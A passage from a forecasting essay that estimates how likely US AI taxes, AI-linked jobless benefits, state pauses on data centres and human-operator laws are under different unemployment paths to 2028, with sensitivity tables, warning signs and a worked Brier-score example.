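| Paths at 50, 25 and 25 per cent | AI tax | 4% | 5% |
| Paths at 50, 25 and 25 per cent | AI-linked benefits | 7% | 10% |
| A tax that passes is twice as likely to become law | AI tax | 4% | 8% |
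| Everyone blames AI on the high path | AI tax | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| Two-thirds of extensions on the middle and high paths mention AI | AI-linked benefits | 7% | 11% |
| Maine's chance is 40 per cent | Data centre pauses | 44% | 32% |

A much gloomier economic forecast adds only about one percentage point to the chance of a tax, while a president more willing to sign one would double that chance. Studying Trump's position is therefore more useful for improving the tax estimate than studying employment figures. The forecast for jobless benefits depends heavily on both the economy and the wording of the law, and the wording is harder to predict.

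These calculations assume that the chance on each path stays the same when the probabilities of the paths change. If a wave of AI layoffs made a recession more likely, it would probably also make people more likely to blame AI, and both tables would then understate the change.

### Published forecasts

The economists whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed expected unemployment of 6 per cent in 2030 if AI progressed rapidly. If unemployment rose in a straight line from 4.0 per cent in November 2026 to that rate at the end of 2030, it would be about 4.8 per cent in June 2028, which is still on the low path. The survey therefore supports giving that path most of the weight. It is less useful for judging the high path, because a typical forecast for 2030 doesn't show how likely a recession is before then.

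The same economists disagreed far more about the share of adults who would be in the labour force. Under rapid progress, their forecasts of that share in 2050 ranged from about 45 to 65 per cent. If AI pushes people out of the labour force before 2028, unemployment could stay below 5 per cent while anger grows, and the low-path estimates for a tax and for AI-linked benefits would be too low.

Hall predicts that once people blame AI for a large rise in unemployment, they will demand moratoria on AI in particular sectors, workers' consent to automation and far heavier taxes than the laboratories have offered. This is consistent with an 8 per cent chance that a tax is enacted on the high path, because he is forecasting demands rather than laws. He also expects that a rise in unemployment of five or six points would very likely wipe out the Republicans in the 2028 elections. If so, the heaviest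 legislation would come in 2029.

Gabriel Weinberg, in *Will the AI backlash spill into the streets?*, puts more weight than Hall does on how long unemployment stays high. Complaints about privacy and misinformation have lasted for years without producing sweeping federal laws, but he thinks job losses could be different because they directly affect people of both parties. If AI spreads slowly from one industry to the next, though, the protests may never be concentrated in one place at one time. A weakness of the three paths is that they ignore duration. Congress would respond more to a year of unemployment at 5.9 per cent than to two months at 6.2 per cent, yet the forecast puts the year at 5.9 on the middle path and the two months at 6.2 on the high one.

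Prediction markets can be used to check the path probabilities, since exchanges such as Kalshi list contracts on economic statistics. Suppose a contract pays $1 if unemployment passes 6 per cent by June 2028 and costs 14 cents. A buyer could otherwise earn about 6 per cent in interest over the 18 months to that date, so the price implies a probability of about 0.14 × 1.06, or 15 per cent, unless the exchange itself pays interest. Traders also tend to overpay for long shots, so this estimate should be lowered somewhat. If a heavily traded market gave 15 per cent, the path probabilities could become 65, 20 and 15 per cent, and the chance of AI-linked benefits would rise from 7 to 8 per cent. Markets on whether a particular bill will pass are less reliable, since few people trade them and their rules may define an AI tax differently from this forecast.

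### Signs that should change the estimates

The earliest warning would probably come from the Sahm rule, which signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous twelve months. The rule gave a false alarm in 2024, so a new signal should change the estimates, but it wouldn't be conclusive. The new estimates below are the author's judgement or follow from the inputs above.

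| Sign | What to change | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The Sahm rule signals a recession by mid-2027 | Paths become 15, 40 and 45 per cent | AI tax 6%, AI-linked benefits 16% |
| Output grows for two quarters while payrolls shrink | Half of extensions on the middle and high paths mention AI | AI-linked benefits 9% |
| A budget plan in 2027 tells committees to raise money from AI companies | Chance that Congress passes a tax on the low path rises to 60 per cent | AI tax 9% on the low path |
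| Trump endorses a levy on AI companies | Chance that a tax becomes law if passed rises to 50 per cent on the low path | AI tax 10% on the low path |
| Maine enacts a pause | Maine's chance becomes 100 per cent | Data centre pauses 60% |
| Maine's new governor drops the idea | Maine's chance becomes zero | Data centre pauses 15% |
| California's new governor vetoes a truck bill | Chance in other states only | Human-operator law 20% |

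Polls that ask a question such as "What is the main reason more people are out of work?" would also help, by replacing the 60 per cent guess about blame with a measurement. More polls showing that Americans dislike AI should not change the forecast, because Americans have disliked it for years. New York's order expires by July 2027, and a renewal would suggest that other states' pauses will last longer than their first deadline.

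A forecaster should write these changes in a table now. Doing so makes it harder to decide, after a dramatic month, that any piece of news supports the forecast.

### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how far a set of probabilities was from what happened:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × sum of (*f* − *o*)²

*N* is the number of questions, *f* is the forecast probability from 0 to 1, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25.

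Suppose that by the end of 2028 at least two more states have paused data centres and none of the other four outcomes has happened.

| Outcome | Forecast | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tax | 0.04 | 0 | 0.0016 |
| Shorter week | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| AI-linked benefits | 0.07 | 0 | 0.0049 |
| Data centre pauses | 0.44 | 1 | 0.3136 |
| Human-operator law | 0.42 | 0 | 0.1764 |
| Average | | | 0.099 |

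Someone who expected a strong backlash and gave probabilities of 40, 10, 50, 80 and 60 per cent, in the same order, would score 0.164. A sceptic who gave every outcome a probability of zero would score 0.200, entirely because of the data centre pauses. If the forecast's probabilities are right, it would score about 0.12 on average, so a score of 0.099 would be slightly lucky.

The path estimates can be scored too, but only for the path that occurs. If unemployment peaks at 4.6 per cent, the estimated 25 per cent chance of AI-linked benefits on the high path will remain untested.

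Five questions are too few to separate skill from luck, and questions about unlikely events add almost nothing to a forecaster's score unless the events happen. If no AI tax passes, a forecaster who gave it a 4 per cent chance has a squared error of 0.0016 on that question, and one who gave it 1 per cent has 0.0001. That difference is no real evidence about who was right. Asking separately whether each of the other 49 states will pause data centres would give a better test.
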